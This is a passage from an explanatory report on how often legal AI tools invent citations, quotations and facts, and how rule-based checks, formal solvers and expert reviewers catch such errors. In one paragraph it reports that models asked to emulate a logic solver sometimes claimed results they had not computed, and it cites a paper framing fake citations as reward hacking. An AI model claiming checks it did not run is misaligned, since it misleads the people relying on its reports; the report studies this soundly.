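GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, and half the cases it cited had more than 500 citations each. For one GPT-4o release, the median was only 105. GPT-4o made far fewer errors than GPT-3.5 even though it cited less familiar cases. GPT-4o also drew on a wider range of cases than any other model in the experiment, so a preference for obscure cases doesn't obviously explain GPT-5.1's higher error rate.

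Newer models also put more citations in each document, so checking takes longer even when the error rate stays the same. Obscure cases take longer to verify than famous ones.

These percentages include only non-existent cases and mismatched names. A brief could cite twenty real cases that don't support the claims they're cited for and still have a hallucination rate of zero. The omitted errors could easily outnumber the counted ones, as they seem to have when Savelka and colleagues tested GPT-4 without retrieval.

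### Statutes and precedents

Choi, Sakaguchi and Yamada (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam*, counted false statutes and false precedents separately. They gave three models 21 essay questions from the Japanese bar exams of 2021 to 2023. Each model answered every question three times, for a total of 189 answers: with the question alone, with sample questions and answers added, and with the text of relevant statutes added as well.

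A law graduate then identified every mention of a statute or precedent. A mention counted as false if its name or number didn't match a real source, or if it misquoted the source. Of 441 mentions of precedents, 295 (66.9%) were false, compared with 381 of 2,575 mentions of statutes (14.8%).

Supplying the statutes helped all three models, but by very different amounts. The table shows each model's false mentions of statutes and precedents combined.

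| Model | Question only | With sample answers | With sample answers and statutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 236 of 681 (34.7%) | 177 of 574 (30.8%) | 126 of 552 (22.8%) |
| GPT-4o | 12 of 103 (11.7%) | 16 of 139 (11.5%) | 17 of 166 (10.2%) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 21 of 144 (14.6%) | 53 of 301 (17.6%) | 18 of 356 (5.1%) |

Claude 3 Opus improved most. Its rate fell from 17.6% to 5.1% once it had the statutes, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. One of the researchers selected the statutes by hand for each question, so a real search tool would probably help less. The added material contained no precedents, and the combined figures don't show whether the models' use of precedents improved.

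OpenAI's o3 produced 539 of the 676 false mentions (80%), so the overall rates describe o3 more than the other two models. GPT-4o looks much safer in the table, but it cited very little. The law professors who graded the essays also gave it the lowest marks, an average of 16 to 18 out of 100 depending on the setting. Claude 3 Opus had the highest average, 37, when given the statutes.

The false-mention rate also varied by subject, from 14.8% in administrative law to 41.4% in criminal procedure. Only one annotator labelled the mentions, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed. All three models are now several generations old.

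### Errors over a whole task

*LexAgentHallu*, a test of legal agents by Zhou and colleagues, includes more recent models. Its 3,414 items cover 17 areas of law and six types of task, including knowledge questions, case analysis and predicting judgments. Of its 27 classes of error, 19 concern legal substance, meaning authorities, doctrine, procedure and the application of law to the facts. The other eight are errors in how the agent worked, such as concluding too early, forgetting earlier information or misreading search results.

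Zhou and colleagues tested 18 agents. Fifteen combined one of five general models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with one of three frameworks that organise planning and searching. The other three were models built for legal search. The best agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro in the ReAct framework, made at least one error in 89.0% of its runs, and the worst did so in 98.7%.

Errors of substance occurred in 87.5% to 94.4% of runs, depending on the agent. Errors of process varied much more between agents, from 46.2% to 93.1%. Even when agents answered an objective question correctly, their work contained an error of substance 68% of the time on average, and at least 61% of the time for every agent.

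Zhou and colleagues selected for hard questions, so these rates don't estimate how often errors occur on everyday legal questions. For questions with a fixed answer, they ran six other models four times each and kept only the questions answered incorrectly in all 24 attempts.

The rates are also high because a run counts as faulty if it has a single error of any class. Longer tasks give an agent more opportunities to make one. Nearly every run on case analysis contained an error of substance, compared with 82% on knowledge questions. In addition, a language model judged the runs, using item-specific checklists that legal experts had verified. Even a fairly accurate judge could inflate the total, because it checks for 27 classes of error. If it wrongly flagged each class in 5% of cases, independently of the others, it would report at least one error in 75% of flawless runs.

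Zhou and colleagues also report the share of applicable error classes that an agent triggers, which is less sensitive to a single error. For substantive errors, this share ranged from 26% to 36%. A typical run still contained several kinds of error, but most of the possible kinds did not occur.

### Invented case facts

Most of these figures concern statements about the law. They are little help in estimating how often a model changes the facts of a dispute when it has the record, as when it summarises testimony or drafts a judgment from a case file.

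*LexAgentHallu* has a class for invented case facts, and its classes on applying law to facts are relevant to over 89% of its items. But its main rates combine all substantive errors, so a run that invents a date counts the same as one that cites the wrong paragraph of a statute.

The Japanese exam questions also supplied detailed facts, but the annotator checked only the laws and precedents. The graders commented on 104 of the answers. Among these, they criticized weak application to the facts in 36% of the answers written from the question alone and 28% of those written with the statutes. Supplying the statutes thus seems to have improved the handling of facts less than it improved citations. However, weak application covers more than invented facts, since an essay can use the facts badly without changing any.

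*Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) treats hallucination as inherent and concentrates on helping people find omissions and unsupported claims. A deposition is sworn testimony taken before trial, and a summary may attribute something to the witness that she never said or leave out something she did say. As evidence that the problem is common, the paper cites the 2024 test of commercial tools and the 2023 study of GPT-4, neither of which involved summaries of testimony.

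The rate at which models invent citations is not a reliable estimate of how often they invent facts in summaries. A model summarising a deposition has the source in its prompt, unlike a model citing from memory, so it could invent facts at a much lower rate. The rate per summary could still be high if each summary contains dozens of factual statements.

### Rates per citation, answer and document

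Liu and colleagues' result for GPT-5.1 shows how much the unit matters. Its rate of 6.57% is per citation, but a judge or client might prefer to know how many documents contain at least one false citation. If *p* is the rate per citation, *n* is the number of citations in a document and errors occur independently, the share of documents with at least one error is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The eight models produced about 11 citations per document on average, assuming one document per prompt. With *p* = 0.0657 and *n* = 11, the formula gives 53%, so a model that gets more than 93% of its citations right could still put a false one in over half its documents. For the best GPT-4o release, with *p* = 0.0123, the result is 13%. This would rise to 31% if that model wrote documents with 30 citations at the same error rate per citation.

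Real errors are unlikely to be independent. Suppose GPT-5.1 writes 100 documents with 11 citations each, and about 72 of the 1,100 citations are false. If each false citation is in a different document, about 72 documents are faulty. If the false citations are concentrated in as few documents as possible, only about 7 are faulty. The rate per citation is the same in both cases, so the only way to know how many documents are faulty is to count them.

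Some evidence suggests that legal errors cluster. In *LexAgentHallu*, wrong deadlines and wrong routes of appeal occurred in the same run 2.8 times as often as they would by chance. Zhou and colleagues suggest that one mistake about timing can cause both. If false citations cluster similarly, the true share of faulty documents will be below 53%.

Counting errors per essay instead of per mention can also reverse a ranking. In the Japanese study, 5.1% of mentions were false when Claude 3 Opus was given the statutes, against 11.7% when GPT-4o was given only the question. But Claude cited far more, so its 21 essays contained 18 false mentions and GPT-4o's 21 contained only 12.

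Some researchers split each answer into separate claims and measure errors by claim. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) discusses this approach for tools that use retrieval. It removes much of the penalty for longer answers, but the result depends on how finely researchers divide the text, since "The court dismissed the late appeal" could be one claim or two.

Even if the published rates used a common unit, they would not be comparable, because the tasks differ. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about studies of legal AI, which test general models, commercial research tools or the checking of citations. GPT-4's 58% came from questions about randomly chosen cases, while GPT-3.5's 25% came from citations the model had supplied. When Dahl and colleagues gave both models the same questions, GPT-3.5 did worse than GPT-4, although comparing the 58% and 25%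 would suggest the opposite.

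## What can rule-based checks catch?

Rule-based checks follow a fixed procedure, with no model judging the result. A program with no understanding of law can find two of the four errors in the Pruitt passage this way. It can search a case database for *Harlow v. Tessmer Freight* and find no such case, then search the file for 9 March and find no such date. These checks take little enough computation to run on every document. How much they catch depends largely on how complete the source is and how strictly the program compares the text with it.

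### Looking up a citation

A program that checks American case citations works in four steps:

1. It finds the citations in the text. Free Law Project's *Legal Citation APIs*, published by the nonprofit behind CourtListener, describes a tool called Eyecite that does this.
2. It converts each citation to a standard form, because a search for "US" might otherwise miss a case filed under "U.S." As Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024) explains, the organisation analysed over 50 million citations to list every known reporter and its variants.
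3. It looks up the reporter reference in a database.
4. It compares the case name in the text with the name in the database.

In the third step, according to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup*, a reference can match one case, several cases or none, or it can name a reporter that the system doesn't recognize, as in "33 Umbrella 422". An unrecognized reporter is much stronger evidence of an error than a missing case.

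Liu and colleagues created non-existent citations for their test set by using made-up reporters, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183". A program can catch these with a list of real reporters. *Harlow* cites a real reporter, so the program has to look up the case, or at least have data showing that the reporter hasn't reached volume 612. Models usually get the format of a citation right, so the citations they invent will more often resemble *Harlow*. A test with made-up reporters therefore probably makes invented cases look easier to find than they are.

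The fourth step catches citations that combine two real cases. For example, one model cited "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but that reference belongs to *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* This step can also reject real citations because lawyers abbreviate case names. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI a Fail Safe Against AI Citation Hallucinations* (2025), a journalist tried a checker that relies on CourtListener. It caught the citations he had made up but also rejected real ones whose names he had abbreviated, such as "Detroit Free Press Inc. v. U.S. Dep't of Justice".

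A program can allow for this by accepting names that are similar enough, but then it may also accept "Bowers v. Hardy" for *Bowers v. Hardwick*. Human typing errors make the threshold harder to set. The pre-2022 briefs that Liu and colleagues collected include "Plyer v. Doe" for *Plyler v. Doe*, which a reader would recognise at once.

Short citations are also hard to look up. After citing a case in full, a lawyer may write only "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09". A search for 130 S. Ct. 608 finds nothing, because the case begins on page 599. The program has to connect the short citation to the full one first.

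### Matching quotations

The simplest quotation check searches the source for the quoted words as one unbroken string, so it catches even small changes. In one of Liu and colleagues' test items, the court's phrase "falls within those carve-outs" became "resides within those exclusions", which means the same thing. The check also rejects a quotation that begins "[T]he", although brackets are the accepted way to show that the writer capitalized a lower-case letter.

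Xu, Huo and colleagues (2026) faced a more serious version of this problem with *GRACE*, a dataset of 1,915 legal questions with model-written reasoning and answers, all based on Canadian federal statutes. The models had to quote the statute word for word, and a program checked the quotations before a critic model reviewed a sample of the answers.

A plain substring test can report a shortened quotation as a fabrication even when the quoted words are in the source. In one item, a foreign embassy has bought a house, and an act forbids non-Canadians to buy residential property. As evidence, the model quoted part of the act's definition as "non-Canadian means... (b) a corporation", followed by the words that limit it to corporations formed outside Canada. The model left out a paragraph about individuals between "means" and "(b)" because the buyer was not an individual, as a lawyer would. The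 test reports a fabrication because it searches for the whole quotation in one piece, while the act contains the two parts separately.

Xu and colleagues therefore sorted quotations into six tiers:

| Tier | Condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | The quotation appears in the act character for character | Keep |
| Normalised | It matches after the program evens out spacing and removes bold or italic marks | Keep |
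| Cleaned | It matches after the program also removes quotation marks, section notes and final punctuation | Keep |
| Assembled | It consists of separate fragments, and each appears word for word | Keep |
| Partial | At least half of the fragments appear | Remove |
| Unsupported | It meets none of these conditions | Remove |

A single quotation in either of the last two tiers was enough to remove the whole question.

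Xu and colleagues applied the same matching to quotations from a small model they had trained on GRACE. With the statute in its prompt, the model produced 344 quotations. About 237 matched exactly or after adjusting the spacing, and the more tolerant tiers traced another 39. A stricter test would therefore have rejected 14% of the quotations that came from the statute. Without the statute, the model still produced many quotations, but the program could trace only 16.8% of them.

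Tolerant matching can also let invented quotations through. As described, the assembled tier sets no minimum length for a fragment, so a program could join short phrases from a statute into a sentence the legislature never wrote. Even an exact match can mislead. The same act provides that "nothing in subsection (1) is to be construed as hindering a foreign state" from buying homes for diplomatic purposes. Without its first two words, the quotation still matches character for character but means the opposite.

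### Comparing facts with the record

The same idea works for some case facts. A program can extract every name, date and amount from an analysis and search for each one in the file. In the Pruitt passage it would flag 9 March.

A program that flags dates missing from the file would also flag some correct statements. A good analysis might say that Pruitt's deadline was 2 April, 30 days after the judgment, but the file doesn't contain that date. The program would need another rule for calculating deadlines. It would also miss the error if the analysis said that the court entered judgment on 24 March, because that date is in the file as the day Pruitt filed her notice.

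To catch the wrong date, the program needs a record of which event each date belongs to. For a synthetic scenario, a developer can store the facts in labelled fields (judgment entered: 3 March; notice filed: 24 March) and generate the story from them. Real files are mostly prose, so most of their facts aren't labelled this way. Many invented facts, such as a claim that Pruitt's lawyer had warned her about the deadline, also contain nothing to search for.

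In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to turn Italian tax judgments into structured summaries. They used rules to check the legal references but not the free-text fields, which include the facts. They concluded that checking those fields would essentially require a second language model, which might also hallucinate.

### Format and completeness

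Other rules test whether an output has the right form. Piccioli and colleagues asked the model for XML, a text format with labelled fields, and a program checked that each file was well formed and had the required fields. Under 3% of the outputs had a syntax error and under 5% broke the field rules. When an output failed, the program sent the judgment back to the model until the output passed.

Completeness rules can require an analysis to state an issue, a rule, an application and a conclusion, or to give a page number for every case it cites. Liu and colleagues mention a federal court in Ohio that warned a lawyer it would disregard case citations without page numbers.

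These rules make later checks possible, because a program must read a citation before it can look it up. Passing them is no evidence that the content is true. The citation to *Harlow* has a name, volume, first page, pincite, court and year, so it would pass them all.

### A test on Italian tax judgments

Piccioli and colleagues measured how well their reference check worked. They used DeepSeek V3 to list the legal sources that the judge had relied on in each judgment, so a reference counted as hallucinated if it wasn't in the judgment, even if the source existed.

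For statutes, cases and administrative guidance, the program tried three tests in turn and kept a reference that passed any of them:

1. It searched the judgment for the text of the reference, ignoring capitals, spaces and punctuation.
2. It converted the reference and all the citations in the judgment to standard identifiers, and looked for a match. One such identifier is the European Case Law Identifier, a code for court decisions.
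3. It searched for the number of the reference, and then for its year within 100 characters of that number. For decision 26689/2022, it would look for "26689" with "2022" nearby.

General legal principles, such as proportionality, have no number or year, so two experts with doctorates in tax law listed 182 recognised principles and their variant names. The program kept a principle only if it was on the list and appeared in the judgment.

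The experts then checked the results for 50 randomly chosen judgments, which contained 264 references:

| | Hallucinated | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 29 | 7 | 36 |
| Kept | 2 | 226 | 228 |
| Total | 31 | 233 | 264 |

The check caught 29 of the 31 hallucinated references (93.5% recall). It also flagged 7 of the 233 real ones (a 3.0% false alarm rate), so 29 of its 36 flags were correct (80.6% precision). Removing the flagged references reduced the hallucination rate from 11.7% (31 of 264) to 0.9% (2 of 228). Because the sample was small, the 95% confidence interval for the remaining rate runs from 0% to 2.3%.

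Much of this success came from catching hallucinated principles. Principles made up only 29 of the 264 references but 20 of the 31 hallucinations. In 12 of those 20, the model had taken a phrase from the judgment, such as the taxability of building land, and wrongly labelled it a principle. These were classification errors more than inventions, and the experts' list was well suited to catching them.

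The program's two misses were both court cases, so it caught all 20 false principles. Among the other 235 references, it caught 9 of the 11 hallucinations, a recall of 82%. This reduced the hallucination rate for these references from 4.7% to about 0.9%. But the evidence that the method catches invented statutes and cases comes from only 11 errors, and one more miss would have lowered recall to 73%.

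The two missed cases had the wrong court. Their number and year happened to match figures in the judgment, and the third test doesn't compare courts. Piccioli and colleagues had expected such coincidences to be very rare. Requiring the court to match would catch these errors, but court names can be abbreviated in different ways, so the program would probably reject more sound references. The model also sometimes put several references in one entry, which the program removed only if all of them failed, so false references could remain.

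### When the database is incomplete

Piccioli and colleagues' program had the full text of the judgment, so any reference actually absent from that text was an error by definition. Checking against a case database is less conclusive, because the database may not include every real case.

Liu and colleagues looked up 27,949 citations from appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021. CourtListener did not find 2,854 of them, or about 10%. Most of these used Westlaw or Lexis numbers, the publishers' own identifiers for decisions. When the LawNext journalist tested real cases that had only a Westlaw number, the checker gave the same message as it did for cases he had invented.

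A lookup that treats every missing case as false can therefore have poor precision. In Liu and colleagues' drafting experiment, GPT-5.1 got 6.57% of its citations wrong. At that rate, a lookup checking 1,000 citations would flag about 95 of the 934 real ones, so its precision would be 41% even if it caught all 66 false ones. At the 1.23% rate of the best GPT-4o release, precision would drop to about 11%. The real figures could differ, since AI-drafted documents may cite unpublished decisions more or less often than appellate lawyers do.

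Liu and colleagues tested checking systems on a set that included 132 correct citations that returned no result on CourtListener. A strict lookup rule would have flagged all of them. The systems tested were language models that could search further. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of these citations as false, GPT-5 flagged 25.0%, and Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, flagged 10.9%.

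Gaps in the database also limit checks of page numbers. Of the opinions that the agents retrieved, 19.9% had no usable text or no page numbers. If an opinion has text but no page numbers, a program can confirm that it contains a quotation, but not that the quotation is on the cited page.

An incomplete index can also distort research on hallucination. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) corrects an earlier version of the same paper, which had checked a model's statute citations against a sparse index and reported that 13% to 21% were hallucinated. All 54 distinct citations that the index flagged for one system were real. The earlier version had called the check cautious, assuming that it raised too many alarms but missed nothing, but the correction notes that the experiment never measured what the check missed. With a much fuller index, the same kind of check could identify invented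 article numbers with high precision.

One remedy is a third label for citations that a program can neither confirm nor reject. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) records a legal citation as unverifiable if CourtListener has no match. This avoids calling real citations fake but can leave many citations that still need checking. In that study, 35.4% of the 40,840 academic and legal citations were labeled unverifiable.

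The label also mixes real sources with invented ones. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) used a similar "unresolved" category for academic references, which included both real papers with incomplete records and fabrications that partly matched something else. The program's labels agreed with a manual check on 75 of 100 references. Someone still has to look up the unresolved references, and looking up a Westlaw number usually requires a subscription.

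### Checking conclusions with formal logic

All these checks compare pieces of text. Formal logic can test whether a conclusion follows, if someone first translates the rule and the facts into formulas. A program called an SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver then works out whether a set of formulas can all be true together.

Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026), in *Know Your Limits*, define three results for a set of premises *P* and a claim *H*:

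- *P* entails *H* if *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true.
- *P* contradicts *H* if *P* and *H* cannot both be true.
- Otherwise the claim is neutral, meaning that the premises don't settle it.

In Pruitt's case, the premises would be that the court entered judgment on day 0, that she filed her appeal on day 21, and that an appeal filed within 30 days of entry is on time. The premises entail "the appeal was on time" because it must be true if they are. But "the court of appeals must reverse" could still be true or false, so the solver would label it neutral. That label would flag an unsupported conclusion that no database lookup can find.

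*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes a small checker of this kind for law written as formal programs. It argues that the checker can be trusted because the code is short, the language model has no influence on it, and the solver's methods are mathematically sound for the types of arithmetic involved. That guarantee does not cover the translation into formulas. If the formulas include a false rule that every timely appeal succeeds, the solver will confirm that the court must reverse. If they omit the 60-day limit for cases against the government, the solver will wrongly classify an appeal filed on day 40 in such a case as late.

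Wang and colleagues tested how well language models do the translation. They used clauses from real non-disclosure agreements, each paired with a claim that the clause might entail, contradict or leave open. Five models translated these into formulas for Z3, a widely used solver. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% with Llama 3.1 8B to 74.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Always choosing the most common label would have scored 48%, according to the paper, and two of the five models scored lower.

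For catching unsupported conclusions, the most important mistake is accepting a claim that the contract leaves open. When the models judged the claims directly, they made this mistake on 12.1%–30.4% of all items. With the solver, every model made it less often, and the range fell to 1.1%–12.6%. But every model also raised more false alarms by treating entailed claims as open, and the range for that mistake rose from 1.3%–9.8% to 5.4%–27.3%. Some of the improvement may not be real, because the listed misclassifications account for only 12 of the 25.5 percentage points of error for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Formulas that did not run properly may account for part of the rest.

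Many of the false alarms come from assumptions that lawyers make without stating them. For example, a contract may restrict the use of confidential information to the purpose for which one party disclosed it. An ordinary reading would rule out any purpose not stated in the agreement, and the original dataset was labelled on that basis. In strict logic this doesn't follow, because the clause never says that the agreement states the purpose. When Wang and colleagues relabelled 400 examples by the strict standard, 71 changed from entailed to neutral. Their two annotators agreed on 81% of labels (kappa 0.63), and most of their disagreements were about whether an example was entailed or neutral. The solver would probably raise even more false alarms if it were measured against lawyers' ordinary reading.

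Wang and colleagues also asked each model to apply the formulas itself and report what the solver would find. All five models were more accurate this way than with the real solver, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 reaching 83.0%. However, the models sometimes reported results that conflicted with the solver's and had not done the formal reasoning, so an answer that cites a logical check is not evidence that the check was run.

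*Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that translates statutes into solver constraints in advance, rather than translating contract clauses one at a time, and uses the constraints to test competing arguments. It reports that the system did better than plain language models at choosing statutes and deciding verdicts and sentences. Those scores measure the whole system, so they don't show how many unsupported conclusions the solver itself caught.

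### What text matching cannot decide

Most legal analysis is written in ordinary prose, where a text match cannot establish whether a real source supports the claim attached to it. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) treats checking for that support as separate from detecting fabrication, and much harder. It creates some of its test errors by replacing a citation with another from the same document. The new citation is to a real case on a related subject, with the correct name and reporter reference, so a lookup will not detect the error.

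*LegalCiteTrust* (2026) divides citation errors in Chinese legal research reports into failures of existence, fidelity and applicability. A lookup exposed an existence failure, a "Public Data Management Regulation" that matched no known law. Confirming that a source exists does not establish fidelity, which depends on the source's content, or applicability, which depends on whether the source governs the situation. For example, an index that still lists a repealed article will confirm that the article exists, so a program needs separate data on repeals to detect that it no longer applies.

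In the Italian study, many such errors remained after filtering. The model also had to explain why the judge had cited the more important references. The filter had reduced hallucinated references to 0.9%, but the experts judged only 80.8% of these explanations faithful to the judgment, and the rest misdescribed the role of a source.

A text match also cannot judge whether a conclusion follows. If the Pruitt passage gave the right dates and rule but still said that the court of appeals must reverse, it would pass because every detail would match its source.

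## How reliable is review by lawyers and trained annotators?

A lawyer who read the Pruitt passage would probably notice its unsupported conclusion, which text matching can't detect, and could look up the rule and the case. Whether she caught all four errors would depend on how long she had, what she was looking for and how much she trusted the text. Researchers who build legal datasets have procedures to control some of these conditions. They know much less about how many errors lawyers catch in ordinary work.

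### A review protocol

For a set of model-written analyses, a sound procedure would run roughly as follows:

1. Choose reviewers who know the relevant law. A licence to practise in Ohio doesn't qualify someone to judge an analysis of Chinese securities law.
2. Write guidelines that define each error and include borderline examples.
3. Train the reviewers, then have them label a trial batch that a senior expert has already labelled. Only those who match the expert closely go on.
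4. Give each analysis to two reviewers, who work without seeing each other's labels or knowing which model wrote the text.
5. Calculate their agreement before anyone resolves the disputes, separately for each kind of judgement.
6. Have a more experienced third reader settle the disputes, and revise the guidelines if the same dispute keeps coming up.

If two reviewers each catch 80% of errors independently, both will miss 4%. The third reader sees only cases where they disagree, so those errors stay in the set. The real share is probably higher, because an error that is hard for one lawyer to spot tends to be hard for another. In the worst case, both miss the same 20%, and the second reading catches no additional errors.

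Yu, Lin and colleagues followed most of these steps to build MSLR, a dataset of 1,389 official documents on insider trading in China (*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning and Analyzing Chain-of-Thought Effects in Large Language Models*, 2025). Their legal team consisted of a professor, two doctoral candidates and four master's students. The senior members designed a template with fields such as when the inside information arose, how the trader learned of it and how large the fine was.

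The graduate students trained for two weeks and then annotated 50 trial cases, on which they had to match the professor's annotations 95% of the time. Two annotators then worked independently on each of more than 900 cases, and a third settled their differences. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.832. Alpha is an agreement coefficient like kappa that also works for more than two raters. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so the annotators disagreed about a sixth as much as chance would predict.

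To produce the full dataset, Yu and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, fill in the template. A legal expert then reviewed each document item by item, and a second expert joined where the discrepancies were significant. The resulting dataset has 59,771 entries, or 43 per document. The model's output needed review, since in a first test against the hand-made annotations it filled in about 70% of the fields it should have, and about 77% of those entries were right. Yu and colleagues then improved the prompts for the hardest fields.

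The alpha measures agreement in the hand annotation, where people started with an empty template. In the later item-by-item review, the expert could already see the model's answer, and a reviewer may accept a plausible wrong date that she would never have written herself. Good agreement in the hand annotation therefore doesn't show that the review was equally reliable.

For *PLAWBENCH*, a Chinese test of practical legal work, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) recruited 39 experts to write 850 problems with reference answers and scoring rubrics. All had passed the national legal qualification exam. One expert drafted each case and its answer, and another reviewed the draft blind for logical inconsistencies. Senior experts settled any remaining disputes. The 17 annotators whose work best fitted the researchers' requirements led the checking, and professors at two universities audited a random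 20% of the finished cases.

This took three hours per problem on average, or about 2,550 hours for the whole set. Most of the problems are far more open than the fields in MSLR, and Shi and colleagues explain that they valued sound reasoning over the usual duplicate labelling because legal questions seldom have a single correct answer. That choice is reasonable, but it means agreement can't be calculated, because a reviewer who criticises someone else's draft doesn't produce an independent answer.

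Shi and colleagues describe the professors' audit as positive, but a count of faults would be more informative. Even if an audit of 170 cases finds no faults, the true fault rate could be as high as about 1.8% (by a standard rule, the upper 95% limit is 3 divided by the number of cases).

### Definite answers and matters of judgement

Reviewers who disagree about whether *Harlow v. Tessmer Freight* exists, or when the deadline under Rule 4(a)(1)(A) starts to run, can find a definite answer in the source. Checking isn't always quick. In LSJ's *The Sirens' Song of GenAI*, someone who had marked student assignments describes how hard it was to verify whether the cited sources supported the text. But with more time, careful reviewers should come closer to agreement.

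More time may not settle whether an argument is sound. Suppose Pruitt had filed four days late because her lawyer misread the calendar. A federal court can extend the deadline for "excusable neglect", and two competent lawyers could grade the same analysis of whether the mistake qualifies differently, even after a long discussion.

Published agreement figures loosely fit this distinction. The table adds MSLR to two studies from earlier sections. One examined commercial research tools, and in the other, Wang and colleagues relabelled claims about non-disclosure agreements according to strict logic.

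| What the raters decided | Raw agreement | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| What to enter in each field for an insider trading case (Yu and colleagues) | – | alpha 0.832 |
| Whether a research tool's answer was accurate, incomplete or hallucinated (*Hallucination-Free?*) | 85.4% | kappa 0.77 |
| Whether a claim follows from a contract, contradicts it or remains open (Wang and colleagues) | 81% | kappa 0.63 |

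Raters agree most when extracting information from a document and least when deciding what follows from it. But three studies with different raters, labels and material are weak evidence for a general rule. Raw agreement in the last two rows differs by only about four points. The kappas are further apart because more agreement would be expected by chance on the contracts, about 49% compared with 37% in the other row.

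None of the figures separately covers the simplest question, whether a cited case exists. None covers open-ended reasoning either, such as an argument about excusable neglect, which leaves more room for disagreement than strict logic. Legal experts graded 380 pieces of model-written reasoning for MSLR as A, B or C, but the agreement rate that Yu and colleagues report compares those grades with a language model's, so it doesn't show how often two experts would have given the same grade.

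Guidelines can turn some matters of judgement into definite questions. In PLawBench, the experts divided each problem into small scoring points, around 14 for a typical case analysis. One problem concerns a couple who divorced on paper, went on living together and then won a lottery. An answer earns points for stating that they own the winnings jointly in equal shares, and for citing the Civil Code article on joint ownership. Where the order of reasoning matters, an answer earns points only if it follows that order. In a copyright case, for example, it must establish that an image is a protected work before it discusses infringement. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the same answer to the lottery problem scored 76.5 out of 80 without a rubric and 49 with one.

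The rubric makes graders more consistent partly because it specifies in advance what a good answer contains. Graders may therefore all deduct points from a model that reaches a defensible result through reasoning the rubric doesn't include. The choice of standard can matter as much as the choice of reviewer, as it did when Wang and colleagues switched from an ordinary reading of the contracts to a strictly logical one.

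### How errors in the answer key affect other checks

Developers usually test a rule-based check or a critic model by comparing its flags with expert labels, so errors in those labels make the test results inaccurate.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 analyses are faulty. A lawyer catches 90% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones, so she marks 135 as faulty, 90 of them correctly. If her labels are used to score a perfect check, which flags exactly the 100 faulty analyses, its measured precision is 90% because she agrees with 90 of its flags. Its measured recall is 90 out of 135, or 67%, so it appears to miss a third of the errors. A check that reproduced all of her labels, including the mistakes, would score 100% on both measures.

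The agreement between two lawyers gives a rough idea of how large this problem is. If they label each analysis as sound or faulty, and each is right with probability *a*, independently of the other, they will agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

Agreement of 81% then implies that each lawyer is right about 89% of the time. A perfect check would match either lawyer's labels on only about 89% of the analyses. If a critic model matches one lawyer's labels on 95%, it must share some of her mistakes. Ranking two critics by such scores could therefore favor the one whose errors are more like hers.

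Assuming that lawyers make mistakes independently can overstate their accuracy, because lawyers with similar training often make similar mistakes. If they do, two lawyers who agree 81% of the time could each be right less than 89% of the time.

### Trials with law students

Several randomised trials have measured the work people produce with AI. In the first (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2024), law students with access to GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

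*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared as a preprint in March 2025, tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, and Vincent AI, a commercial product that retrieves legal sources. The preprint covered 127 upper-level students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, a page by Clio, which now sells Vincent, gives 137 students for the published version.

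Each student did six assignments like those a junior lawyer might receive, such as writing a memo or analysing a complaint. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), the University of Michigan Law School's magazine, each student did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent AI, in a randomised arrangement.

LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025) reports the preprint's finding that both tools improved the quality of students' work on four of the six assignments, by about 10% to 28% with o1-preview and 8% to 15% with Vincent AI. Students also finished five of the six sooner, saving 12% to 28% of their time with o1-preview and 14% to 37% with Vincent AI. Their work was clearer, better organised and more professional, and o1-preview also deepened the analysis in three assignments. But the evidence that either tool made the work more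 accurate was mixed. A supervisor who treats polished writing as a sign of careful research would therefore be more easily misled by AI-assisted work.

The graders found 11 hallucinations in work done with o1-preview and 3 in work done with Vincent AI. If all 127 students completed their assignments, they produced 254 pieces of work with each tool, which gives about 4 hallucinations per 100 pieces for o1-preview and 1 per 100 for Vincent AI. These counts are small, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 6% of the time if both tools were equally prone to hallucination and each error arose independently. LLRX reports that students using Vincent AI produced hallucinations at roughly the same rate as students using no AI, so false statements also appear in legal work that people write unaided.

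All these errors remained after whatever checking the students did. Measuring how well they checked would require knowing how many errors the tools originally made. For example, if o1-preview made 20 errors and 11 remained, the students caught 45%, but if it made 110 and 11 remained, they caught 90%. The trial's registration, *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry, 2024), lists productivity and work quality as the outcomes, not error detection.

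Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz later ran a trial with about 100 upper-level law students to test whether using AI prevents people from learning the law they are writing about (Minnesota Law, *Research Insights*). This matters for review because someone who hasn't understood a rule can't tell when a model has misstated it. The students wrote a memo summarising the law from a set of materials, answered multiple-choice questions on it, applied it to a set of facts in a second memo, and revised that second memo (Law360, *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*).

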